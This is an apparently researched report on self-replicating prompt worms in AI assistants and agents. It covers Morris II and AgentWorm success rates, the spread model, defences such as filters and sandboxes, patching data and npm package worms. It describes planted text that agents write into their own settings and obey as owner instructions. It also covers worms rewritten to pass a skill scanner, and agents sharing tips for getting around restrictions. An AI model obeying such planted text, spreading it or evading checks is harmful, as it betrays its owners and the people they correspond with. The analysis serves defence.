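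The retrieval figures are also hard to apply to a real mailbox. Each test mailbox held about 100 emails, so a search that returned 20 would include any given email about a fifth of the time by chance. In a separate test, where the search returned 70% of the mailbox, the results included the worm 77% of the time when its email opened with a paragraph about Enron, but only 20% of the time when it opened with a friendly greeting. Even the email written to match the company did only slightly better than chance. In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, 20 results are only 0.2% of the total, so an attacker would need a text that matches the owner's correspondence much more closely.

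Getting a model to copy the worm was much easier than getting the worm's email retrieved. Cohen and colleagues simulated chains of 20 hops in which the model always received the worm's email. Up to the eleventh hop, more than 90% of the outputs contained the worm and private data. By the twentieth, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model was reading. With ten emails to read, the rate stayed at around 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% by the last hop for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

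Morris II has no way to select who receives its messages, and it sends nothing back to the attacker. The private details go to the victim's correspondents, which could embarrass the victim but earns the attacker nothing. A criminal would probably get more from the other payloads that Cohen and colleagues tried, such as a link to a fraudulent website.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version published at a security conference, renames the worm RAGworm. According to its abstract, each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one message in five, this would take about 100 messages in that time, and the recipients would have to include at least 20 people with vulnerable assistants. Some office accounts may be that busy, but the figure is a poor guide to an average user.

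### A worm in the agent's own settings

Morris II only works when a search happens to return it. A worm doesn't depend on search if the agent reads the worm's text at every startup. *AgentWorm*, which first appeared in March 2026 under the name ClawWorm, tests such a design on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal AI agent continuously. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Its agents can run commands and use over 50 messaging services, and each one follows a settings file that it can edit.

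The infection starts in a chat channel that several agents share, where an infected agent presents the worm's text to another agent as a routine set-up step. If the second agent accepts it, it writes the text into its own settings file and from then on treats it as instructions from its owner. It runs the payload every time it starts and passes the text on when it talks to other agents. The text can travel in the message, on a web page the message links to, or inside a skill, which is an add-on from a public marketplace.

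The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five models, with up to three attempts in each. A trial succeeded only if the text got into the settings file, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the text on in an ordinary conversation. That happened in 63% of trials. The last two columns of the table also allow three attempts.

| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Text in the message | Skill |
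|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 96% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 71% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 39% | 90% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 39% | 87% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 31% | 53% |

The 63% figure understates the spread, because agents can pass the text on even when the payload fails. Kimi-K2.5 ran the payload in 48% of trials but passed the text on in 55%. Across the five models, agents passed it on in an average of 73% of trials.

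Repeating the request helped, but less than it would have if the attempts were independent. In that case, GLM-5's first-attempt rate implies that it would have accepted the worm in 86% of trials after three attempts, but it accepted in 56%. A model that refuses once tends to keep refusing, so repeating a request helps an attacker less against some models than repeating attacks helped the Toronto worm.

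The text survives better on some routes than on others. *AgentWorm* followed 90 chains for up to five hops. Worms that travelled as a skill lasted 4.8 hops on average, those on a web page 4.1, and those in the message text 3.0. The model has to write out the message text again at each hop, and the wording gradually weakened. For example, an instruction from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. Skills and web pages last longer, but every copy relies on the same marketplace entry or web page, so whoever hosts it can stop new infections by taking it down.

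All the agents in the tests ran on one physical machine and talked through a simulated channel, with no human conversation around the worm's messages. The researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often in real channels, where people might notice a strange request to change an agent's settings.

### The factors multiplied together

The formula R = *a·v·p·T* also applies to prompt worms. *a·T* is the number of new people an infected assistant writes to before somebody removes the worm's text, and *v* is the share of them who use a similar assistant. *p* is the product of three probabilities: that the text is in the model's context when it writes, that the model copies it, and that the message goes out unchanged.

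Suppose an infected assistant writes to 100 new people, 20% of them use a similar assistant, the text is in front of the model 20% of the time, the model copies it 90% of the time, and half of the infected drafts go out. R is then 1.8. All of these numbers are made up except the 20% for retrieval, which comes from Morris II's small test mailboxes. Changing one factor at a time gives:

| Change | R |
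|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| A new model copies the text 40% of the time | 0.8 |
| Only 2% of recipients use a similar assistant | 0.18 |
| Every draft goes out automatically | 3.6 |
| 90% of recipients use a similar assistant, as in one company | 8.1 |
| The assistant reads the text every time it writes | 9 |

The last change is the difference between Morris II and *AgentWorm*. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, call Morris II's kind of persistence retrieval-dependent and AgentWorm's kind retrieval-independent. Text stored in the long-term memory of chatbots such as ChatGPT is also retrieval-independent, because the model reads that memory in every conversation. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of self-spreading texts among AI agents, supports the distinction. In its experiments, almost all the spread went through a file that the agent could edit and that the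 software loaded into the agent's instructions. When agents saved the text in some other file, it was much less likely to survive the next hop.

*AgentWorm* estimates that each infected agent infects between 2 and 4.2 others per round of interaction, depending on the AI model. The estimate multiplies the success rate by an assumed five new contacts per round. The paper does not say how long a round lasts, so the estimate gives no speed in days. In the paper's outbreak model, the worm persists even if owners clean half of the infected agents every round, unless each agent has only one contact per round. The conclusion that clean-up cannot contain such a worm therefore depends heavily on the assumed number of contacts.

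### Why the model version matters

A prompt worm is text that works on a particular model. It may stop working when the provider trains a new version, and it has no software flaw to exploit instead. Brodt and colleagues note that each trick for overriding a model's training becomes less effective as providers update their models and filters, although new tricks keep appearing.

Training may have made Anthropic's Sonnet models more resistant to self-replicating prompts. In the Morris II tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the worm almost every time over 20 hops. In August 2026, *Mind Viruses* reported that two models treat self-replication itself as misaligned behaviour. The Sonnet model it tested resisted so strongly that the researchers failed to develop a working text for it, even one that made only a harmless request. The contrast is large, but the experiments used different texts and set-ups,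 so it does not prove that training made the difference.

Updating a model can protect everyone who uses it through its provider at once. A worm that relies on that model would then lose most of its hosts in a day, far faster than owners patched their machines against Code Red. The update wouldn't protect people who run an older open-weight model on their own computers.

A worm benefits when many people use the same model, because an attacker can try texts on one copy of the assistant until one works, and that text will then probably work on other people's copies. Using different models gives only partial protection. The *AgentWorm* messages worked to some extent on models from five developers, and the skill route succeeded in at least 87% of trials on four of them. *Mind Viruses* reports that texts occasionally changed as agents copied them, and that there was some evidence over longer runs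 that versions that spread better became more common. A worm might adapt to a new model this way, but the effect seems to have been weak.

A mixed population can sustain a worm that would die out in any one group alone. Suppose there are two types of agent, and each infected agent infects 0.5 others of its own type and 0.8 of the other type. With both types present, each infected agent infects 1.3 others rather than 0.5, so the worm keeps spreading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through a similar case, also with illustrative numbers, in which the combined R is 1.09 and falls to 0.38 once defenders isolate the agents and clear their stored instructions.

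### Who reads the message before it goes out

Morris II would be easy to spot in a draft, because the copied instructions and the private data appear below the normal reply. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an attacker could hide the instructions from a human reader but not the data. They call such worms "zero-click" in their title, which is accurate only for assistants that send mail without showing it to anyone. Their experiment measured what the model wrote and did not test whether a person would agree to send it.

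There is little data on how often people approve an assistant's actions without reading them, and most of the evidence is indirect. *AgentWorm* collected 14 complaints about OpenClaw's approval system that users posted between February and April 2026. One user loosened the approval setting because approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day. Another reported that choosing to always allow one harmless command also let through any other command. People who complain are not a representative sample of users, so these posts can't show how common unread approvals are, but the time that approvals take is a plausible reason to stop checking them.

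The same paper examined OpenClaw settings files that people had published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Of 50 files from real use, none restricted which commands the agent could run, and none used a sandbox, which confines the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer. About 60% required a login to reach the agent, but this does not help against a prompt worm, because the worm's text arrives through a channel the agent already reads. People who publish their settings may be less careful than others, so the true share of agents with either protection is probably higher than zero.

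Approval also has to cover messages, because an owner who reviews only commands would stop the damage on their own machine but still spread the worm. When the researchers blocked the commands that the payloads needed, no payload ran, but agents still wrote the worm into their settings in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%.

### Defences and their false alarms

Cohen and colleagues built a filter called the Virtual Donkey, which compares each message an AI assistant writes with the emails it has just read. A worm must copy itself into the assistant's message to spread, whereas normal replies rarely repeat long passages from those emails. On Enron emails that the filter had not trained on, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages.

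The filter wrongly flags one legitimate email in 66. This is a low rate for a laboratory test, but worms would be rare in real use. If one message in 10,000 carried a worm, the filter would raise about 150 false alarms for each real one. It warns the user, who then decides whether to send the message, and people who have seen 150 false warnings are likely to ignore the next. Blocking flagged messages automatically would avoid that problem but would also stop the legitimate ones.

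The filter also did worse on unfamiliar mail. On emails from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State, it ranked a worm above a normal message 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the similarity measure (guessing would give 50%). It did better on new payloads and on most new ways of overriding the model. A worm that rewords itself at every hop would be a harder test, because the filter looks for repeated text. But rewording can also weaken the worm's text, as happened from hop to hop in *AgentWorm*.

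Warnings written into the agent's settings worked only moderately. The researchers tested three levels of caution, based on advice that OpenClaw users share. A general warning to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, telling the agent to treat messages as information rather than orders lowered it to 53%, and explicitly forbidding changes to the settings file lowered it to 37%. Once the worm is in that file alongside the warning, the model treats the two as equally trustworthy.

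The sandbox reduced infections to zero on all four models tested, because changes to the settings file vanished when the session ended. This was the strongest result among the defences, but the test did not measure how the sandbox affects ordinary use, where an agent would lose legitimate changes to its settings too. The sandbox would also do little against a worm like Morris II, which is stored in the owner's mail and does not need to change any files.

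Hermes Agent, a different agent program, scans skills for suspicious commands before installing them. Its scanner blocked the original worm every time. The researchers then rewrote the worm, and the new versions passed the scanner and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. This suggests that scanning makes attacks harder but does not reliably stop them.

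*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI will train future models not to reproduce self-replicating prompts, while outside commentators recommend limiting which agents can send or write anything at all. The training could also make models refuse legitimate requests to forward a notice to a whole team. Such requests are common in office mail, and a model that refused them all would be annoying to use. No false-alarm rate for this kind of training seems to be public.

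### Whether one has spread in the wild

As of late 2026, no prompt worm seems to have been confirmed in the wild. Several cases come close but fall short in different ways.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They use the term promptware for text, images or audio that make an application's model behave like malware, and they divide these attacks into seven stages, including movement to other agents, applications or users. The abstract gives the number of attacks that go through four or more stages as at least 21, while the introduction gives 15; the paper's list of cases supports the higher number. Only four of the 36 copy themselves from one agent or user to the next: Morris II, Prompt Infection (October 2024), AgentHopper (December 2025) and ZombieAgent (January 2026). All four appear to be demonstrations by researchers. Ben Nassi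 co-wrote both this paper and the Morris II paper, so this paper's emphasis on worms is not independent of the earlier work.

Other researchers have described a worm for a commercial product without releasing one. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) shows that an email could make Google's Gemini assistant leak the subject lines of other emails. The paper also explains how an attacker could use the leaked contacts to send the same email to more people. In that design the attacker's server writes the new messages, so switching it off would stop the spread.

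On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, an internal system that tests its models by attacking them, had found prompts that copy themselves. In simulations, agents put the text into their own emails and files. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) also lists code comments. Cross reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools, but the finding suggests that an attacker could automate the search for such prompts.

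Criminals have already used planted instructions against agents, but not in a worm. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a file, probably placed by a website, that the security company Forever Security found in a customer's downloads folder. It contained instructions for any coding agent that read it to install malware and hand over login tokens. The company stopped the attack before it did serious damage, and reproduced it on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. As far as the report shows, the instructions did not include passing the file on.

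A Chinese article, 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), describes a May 2026 case as an infection among AI agents. Citing Reuters, it says that agents running on OpenAI's systems made more than 15,000 edits to a small German wiki, including tips for one another on getting around restrictions. That is worrying for other reasons, but the edits are a worm only if they make each agent that reads them copy them onward.

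*Compositional Threat Analysis*, which covers evidence up to 5 August 2026, treats the worms in the literature it reviews as controlled demonstrations. It also lists real worms that spread through software packages, but those copy program code and don't need an AI assistant to read them.

The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that prompt worms are hard to spread. A large outbreak by email would probably be noticed, because the copied text would sit in thousands of mailboxes. A small outbreak among OpenClaw agents might not be, since their owners may rarely read the channels where the agents exchange messages.

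## Vulnerable machines, user habits and defenders

A worm that breaks into machines needs vulnerable targets and enough time for its copies to find them. Laboratory networks have provided plenty of both. In the Toronto experiment, almost every machine was vulnerable, nobody removed any copies, and each copy made another about every four days.

At that rate, R = *v* × *T* / 4 for a worm that spends as long on a machine it cannot enter as on one it can. Here *v* is the vulnerable share of machines and *T* is the average number of days before somebody removes a copy. The table shows the vulnerable share at which R reaches 1.

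| Average time before removal | Vulnerable share needed |
|---|---|
| 4 days | 100% |
| 14 days | 29% |
| 30 days | 13% |
| 122 days | 3% |

The median detection times of 14 and 122 days come from real break-ins in 2025. A worm that worked four times as fast would need only a quarter of each share.

### Unpatched flaws

Much of the public data on patching concerns flaws that attackers are already using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had more than 1,500 of these in its catalogue in February 2026. The telecoms company Verizon tracks how quickly organisations fix them in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43,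 and the median number of these flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records, reports a much shorter median of nine days from detection to closure, the same as before (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has fixed it everywhere. For example, a company might patch most of its laptops in nine days but take six weeks to patch an old server.

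The machine-by-machine data are more useful for estimating a worm's spread. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines still had it, compared with 27% the year before. About 9% had no prospect of a fix in the near term. If nothing else changes, a worm that relies on one such flaw will still be spreading after four weeks only if its R was above 2.9 when CISA listed the flaw. To keep spreading among only the last 9%, it would need a starting R above 11. Code Red, whose copies each made about 1.8 others an hour, would have easily exceeded both thresholds. If each copy instead made one other every four days, copies would need to survive for 12 days for the worm to still be spreading after four weeks, and for 44 days for it to keep spreading among the last 9%, even if every machine had the flaw at the start.

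The share of vulnerable machines is lower than these percentages, because not every machine runs the affected program. If 5% of a company's machines run it and 35% of those lack the patch, the worm can use the flaw on fewer than 2% of the machines it tries.

However, CISA's catalogue covers only some of the flaws that attackers use. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239 flaws under attack in the first half of 2026, against 82 in the CISA list. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the same six months. Both companies sell such data, and their criteria differ, but organisations that use CISA's list to set priorities will probably fix the unlisted flaws more slowly.

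Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) found that over half of vulnerable systems remained unfixed in nearly every product category. Development tools were worst, followed by software for running virtual machines and for managing computers remotely. The last two are particularly worrying because whoever controls them can often control many other machines.

### Passwords, exposed services and home devices

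Patching statistics leave out machines that a worm can enter without a software flaw. A worm can still get into a fully patched machine if it has found the administrator's password on a neighbouring one. Stolen logins were the most common way into the organisations in Verizon's report until the 2026 edition, when exploited flaws overtook them and accounted for 31% of breaches (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Reused passwords also make the share of vulnerable machines harder to estimate in advance, because it can rise during an outbreak as copies of the worm collect more passwords.

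Flaws that attackers can exploit without any action by a user suit a worm best, since a copy doesn't have to wait for anybody to open a file. Rapid7 (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 62% of exploited flaws were of this kind, up from 53% a year earlier, and newly published "missing login" flaws, which leave a service open without a password, rose by 247%. It also counted 146 serious, newly published flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

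Users have meanwhile become harder to fool by email. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that email phishing started 6% of the intrusions the security company investigated in 2025, down from 14% in 2024, while voice phishing rose to 11%. Verizon found that fraudulent texts and calls succeed 40% more often than fraudulent emails. A simple worm that uses a language model only to write tempting emails would therefore depend on a route that has become less common, at least among organisations large enough to hire Mandiant.

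Home devices are probably in much worse condition than office computers, but the patching data come mostly from organisations that pay to have their machines scanned. Many home devices have no administrator, and for some, such as the off-brand TV boxes in the Kimwolf botnet, the maker never added security features. Their owners also tend to leave infections alone, as happened with Conficker. On such devices both *v* and *T* favour a worm, which is more likely to be limited by the computing power available.

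### Time to patch and time to attack

Attackers often start before a patch exists. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the software's maker released a fix. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull this average down a long way, so it does not show that patching is hopeless. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that attackers had attacked 29% of the exploited flaws in its 2025 data on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026* (2026), so the first known attack on roughly three-quarters of exploited flaws came after publication.

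The period after a flaw is published matters most for a worm like Toronto's, which relies on known flaws. Guan and colleagues expect such a worm to use a new flaw within hours of its publication. Even if it took a week, it would still be well ahead of a 43-day median.

Verizon says that AI has already cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Its data are weak evidence for this because they end in October 2025, before the latest models. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to slow patching than to AI, though they expect new models to worsen the problem. Mandiant also does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

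In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, but the number of published flaws rose faster. VulnCheck (2026) calculates that there were 2.7 newly exploited flaws for every 100 published in the second half of 2023, and 1.4 in the first half of 2026. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) says that attackers appear to be exploiting flaws faster than ever. Attackers may be using about as many flaws as before but starting sooner, which would fit both findings.

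The US government has responded by shortening its deadlines. On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three calendar days. Earlier deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA considers whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Meeting three of these four criteria is enough for the three-day deadline. Other flaws get 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade, according to 陳's *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (2026).

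The criteria fit worms well, because worms need flaws that face the internet and allow automated attacks. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that an agency can also meet the deadline by disabling the system or taking it off the internet. This protects the machine even when no patch exists yet. At one agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day rule and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, still doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep to three days. The order doesn't bind private companies, and agencies have 180 days to put it into practice, so it cannot yet have had much effect on the overall share of vulnerable machines.

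### Whether patching still works

Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the Toronto experiment, argues that AI changes which machines are worth attacking. He told AFP (2026) that a human attacker would not have spent time on a corner coffee shop or a rarely used laptop in a basement, even if its software was out of date. An AI agent can, and it can then use the machine to attack more interesting targets. He also argues that owners now have to anticipate every weakness a device might have, including reused passwords and badly configured databases, because the worm is not limited to one flaw.

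A calculation supports his second point. Suppose a company has ten different flaws, each on 2% of its machines, scattered at random. A worm that uses only one flaw can enter 2% of the machines, and patching that flaw stops it. An agent worm that can use all ten can enter about 18%, and patching one flaw lowers this only to about 17%. In the earlier worked example, R was 1 when 2.5% of machines were vulnerable. At those rates, the company would have to patch nine of the ten flaws to stop the agent worm.

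But those rates were for a worm that tries ten machines a day. A worm as fast as the Toronto worm would die out even if the same company left all ten flaws unpatched, as long as the company removed copies within three weeks on average. The company would still lose some machines, and it would have less than three weeks if the worm used a faster model. Patching one flaw does much less to stop an agent worm than it did to stop WannaCry, but defenders can stop the worm in other ways.

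The argument about neglected machines also needs qualifying. Guan and colleagues describe the attacker's cost for each new infection as zero, because the worm runs on stolen hardware, but each infection still takes time. In Toronto each copy made less than one attempt per day, so a copy that spends days on the coffee shop's laptop has less time for other targets. A neglected machine also seldom has a GPU that could run the model, so infecting it extends the worm's reach without adding to its computing power. Such machines therefore become worth attacking mainly once the worm has GPU time to spare. Conventional worms like Mirai already attacked millions of neglected devices because each attempt took so little time and computing power.

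Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University told Live Science that the claim that the worm could target almost any device is "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because malicious software has always been able to attack any connected machine with vulnerable software. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security guidelines, argues in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that its standard controls still defend against the most common attacks. The center has an interest in promoting its own controls, but ordinary measures such as multifactor authentication and limits on which machines can connect to each other work even when nobody knows which flaw the worm will try next.

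### AI on the defenders' side

AI also helps defenders find flaws. VulnCheck identified 1,061 published flaws that researchers had discovered with AI tools, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, told Infosecurity Magazine that, so far, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the software's makers do.

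The 1.3% offers little reassurance, because it is almost the same as the 1.4% for all flaws, and many of the AI-discovered flaws are recent, so attackers have had less time to use them. The 1,061 flaws are stronger evidence for Garrity's view, because the software's maker had the chance to correct each one before an attacker found it.

A patch helps only after owners install it, and the measured results for installation are worse. Qualys's customers fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025 before CISA had listed them, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew by 78%, so the share fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. If AI tools increase the number of published flaws without speeding up installation, they may help a worm for a while, because attackers can learn from each publication where to look. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes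 a similar backlog among the people who receive reports of new flaws, which has forced some reporting programmes to close.

AI could also help install patches. Guan and colleagues recommend automating the tests that check whether a patch is safe, and Abbasi argues that only automatic patching can close the gap. Qualys sells such tools, and neither source reports results from a trial, so it is unclear how much AI could shorten the 43 days. If automation did no more than return the share still unpatched after four weeks from 35% to the previous year's 27%, R for a worm using that flaw would be 23% lower at that point.

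### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's figures are among the best available for *T*, although they describe whole intrusions rather than single copies of a worm. In 2025 the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The rise came mainly from espionage and from North Korean workers hired under false identities, both with a median of 122 days. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker told them in 14%, usually to demand money.

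R depends on the mean time to discovery, which a few long intrusions can raise well above the median. If every intrusion had the same chance of discovery each day, a median of 14 days would imply a mean of about 20, and the vulnerable share the Toronto worm needs would fall from 29% to 20%. A worm that never revealed its presence would also last longer than ransomware, since the attackers themselves revealed 44% of ransomware cases.

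A worm has to keep attacking, so it is harder to hide than a spy who tries to stay quiet. Defenders who find one copy will also search for others, so a copy made just before the discovery may last only hours. Both differences would bring a copy's average lifetime below Mandiant's figures, but by an unknown amount.

However, the search can miss routers and the appliances that connect remote staff to a company's network, because these often cannot run monitoring software. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool that attackers install on such equipment, lasted 393 days on average, while many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. A single copy left on such a device could restart an outbreak that seemed to be over.

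Patching doesn't remove copies either. CISA warns that a patch "generally does not evict a threat actor", as ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports. A patch lowers *v* but doesn't change *T*, so a company that patches during an outbreak still has to find the copies that got in earlier. CISA's order therefore also requires agencies to check for signs of a break-in when a flaw meets all four of the order's criteria, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

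### What each defence interrupts

Endpoint monitoring is software on each machine that watches running programs and reports or stops suspicious ones. It can interrupt a worm when the worm tries to gain administrator rights, installs its own software or starts its new copy. This lowers the success rate *p* and shortens *T*. Older products look for known malicious files, which helps little against a worm that writes new commands for each target. Kutscher recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead, although this produces more false alarms.

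Segmentation limits where a copy can go next. Suppose 10% of a company's 1,000 machines are vulnerable. In an undivided network, a worm can eventually reach all 100. If the company splits the network into 20 closed parts of 50 machines, a worm that gets into one part can infect only about five machines before it runs out of targets. Its initial R is the same in both networks, because one machine in ten is vulnerable in each. Real networks are never completely closed, so the outcome depends on how often a copy lands on a machine with access to several parts. For this reason, Mandiant advises companies to isolate the systems that manage virtual machines and backups most strictly.

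A credential reset replaces passwords and login keys that the worm may have stolen. It keeps the worm out of machines it could enter only with those credentials, but it doesn't fix software flaws or stop copies that are already running. Running copies need to be removed first, because they can steal the new credentials too. Mandiant also recommends administrator rights that expire after a short time, which limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password before anyone notices the theft.

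If a company restores a machine from a backup that still has the old flaw, the worm can reinfect it, as happened with devices infected by Mirai. Mandiant suggests preparing restored systems on an isolated network to prevent this.

### The signs an agent worm gives off

An agent worm leaves more traces than most intruders. A copy that brings its own model has to transfer many gigabytes. The model then fills most of a large GPU's memory, so the owner's work on that machine may slow down or fail to start. A company that uses its GPUs every day would probably notice this within hours, but one with an idle GPU might have to monitor the GPU's power use or temperature to detect the worm. The prototype also added its own login keys to one machine after another and contacted its other copies through unusual network ports. A version built to hide might avoid some of these traces.

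Failed attacks are harder for such a worm to avoid, at least with today's small models. In Toronto about two attempts failed for every one that produced a copy, which suggests another way to estimate R. If defenders notice a fraction *d* of all attempts and remove the copy responsible at once, a copy makes 1/*d* attempts on average before it is gone. About 32% of attempts on vulnerable machines produced a copy, so

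R = 0.32 × *v* / *d*

If monitoring detected one attempt in three, R would stay at about 1 even if every machine were vulnerable. At the company where the worm can enter 18% of the machines, detecting one attempt in 17 would be enough. The worm's speed does not appear in this formula because a faster worm is also detected sooner, but speed does matter if defenders take days to act on an alert, as they often do. A better model would fail less often, but even one that never failed would only triple R, unless it also got better at hiding its successful attempts.

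Evidence about the real value of *d* is thin. Guan and colleagues cite a 2025 risk assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in which none of 17 models completed a full attack against state-of-the-art defences. They also cite an experiment in which an AI agent called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a large organisation's live network. These results are compatible, because security testers look for weaknesses with the owner's permission, and doing this well does not show that an attacker would escape detection. ARTEMIS also relied on large closed models, and neither test involved an agent that copies itself. Newer models would probably do better than the 17, but a worm would have to get past the same defences on every machine it tries.

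## What has spread outside the laboratory

Self-replicating malware spread widely in 2025 and 2026, and AI agents broke into several real organisations. But no public report up to mid-November 2026 seems to describe a program that relied on a language model to copy itself from victim to victim. The table shows how close the main cases came.

| Case | Did it copy itself? | What a language model did | How far it got |
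|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud and related package worms, from September 2025 | Yes | Nothing during the spread, though one may have helped write the code | Hundreds of software packages in each large wave |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | No | Wrote the malware's scripts as it ran | No victims (a university prototype) |
| PROMPTFLUX, 2025 | It contained code to do so | Was meant to rewrite the malware | No known victims |
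| LameHug, July 2025 | No | Wrote commands for collecting files | Emails to Ukrainian government bodies |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | No | Most of the hacking | About 30 targets, a few breached |
| A Claude model's package, disclosed July 2026 | No | All of the work | 15 systems |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | No copy reported | All of the work | One company's systems |

### Worms in the npm registry

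The Shai-Hulud worm spreads through npm, a public registry where programmers share JavaScript packages, ready-made components for other software. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on 16 September that it had infected at least 187 packages, including several from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the number at over 500.

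Shai-Hulud was a true worm because nobody had to direct its spread. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for login tokens and published them on GitHub. If it found an npm token, it logged in as that developer and released infected versions of the developer's other packages, which then reached everyone who installed them.

The worm did not need a flaw in the victim's software. Its vulnerable share was the fraction of installing machines that held a usable publishing token. Many developers raised that fraction by keeping long-lived tokens on their machines and build servers. Many projects also accepted the newest version of a package automatically, so an infected release could arrive without anyone choosing it.

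A second version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, infected 796 packages in November 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). These packages had over 20 million combined downloads a week, or nearly three million a day. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) draws on over 30,000 GitHub repositories (project folders) that the worm filled with stolen data. That is about one for every 100 daily downloads, and many held duplicates. Most downloads were probably of clean versions, so a package's popularity is a poor guide to how many machines a worm infected.

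Only 23% of the infections Wiz could classify were on developers' own machines. Most of the others were on servers that build and test software automatically, where nobody watches installations. Two packages accounted for over 60% of infections, so removing those two early would have prevented most of the damage.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked the waves that followed between April and June 2026. The table combines its counts with the earlier ones.

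| Date | Where the wave started or was concentrated | Infected npm packages |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Various developers | Over 500 |
| November 2025 | AsyncAPI, PostHog and others | 796 |
| 29 April 2026 | Tools for SAP developers | 4 |
| 11 May 2026 | TanStack, a set of tools for building websites | 169 |
| 19 May 2026 | AntV, a set of charting tools | 323 |
| 1 June 2026 | Red Hat's cloud services | At least 32 |

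These counts overstate how many times the worm spread from one account to another. Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected up to 100 packages with each token it stole, so eight accounts could in principle have produced the whole November total. On 19 May, attackers took over one maintainer's account and released infected versions of the 323 packages in about an hour. If all of them came from that account, they count as one step in the worm's spread.

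The wave of 11 May is better evidence of spread from one developer to another. It started with 42 TanStack packages and reached 169 by the end of the day. But 76 of the 127 later packages belonged to just two groups, UiPath's automation tools and a set of aviation packages.

### How the registry stopped the waves

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that the company, which owns npm, removed over 500 infected packages in response to the September wave and blocked new uploads that matched the malware. In the November wave, the last infected package that Datadog Security Labs saw appeared at 6 p.m. UTC on the 24th, the day researchers identified the new worm. GitHub could remove a package for everyone at once, whereas stopping Code Red required thousands of owners to repair their own machines.

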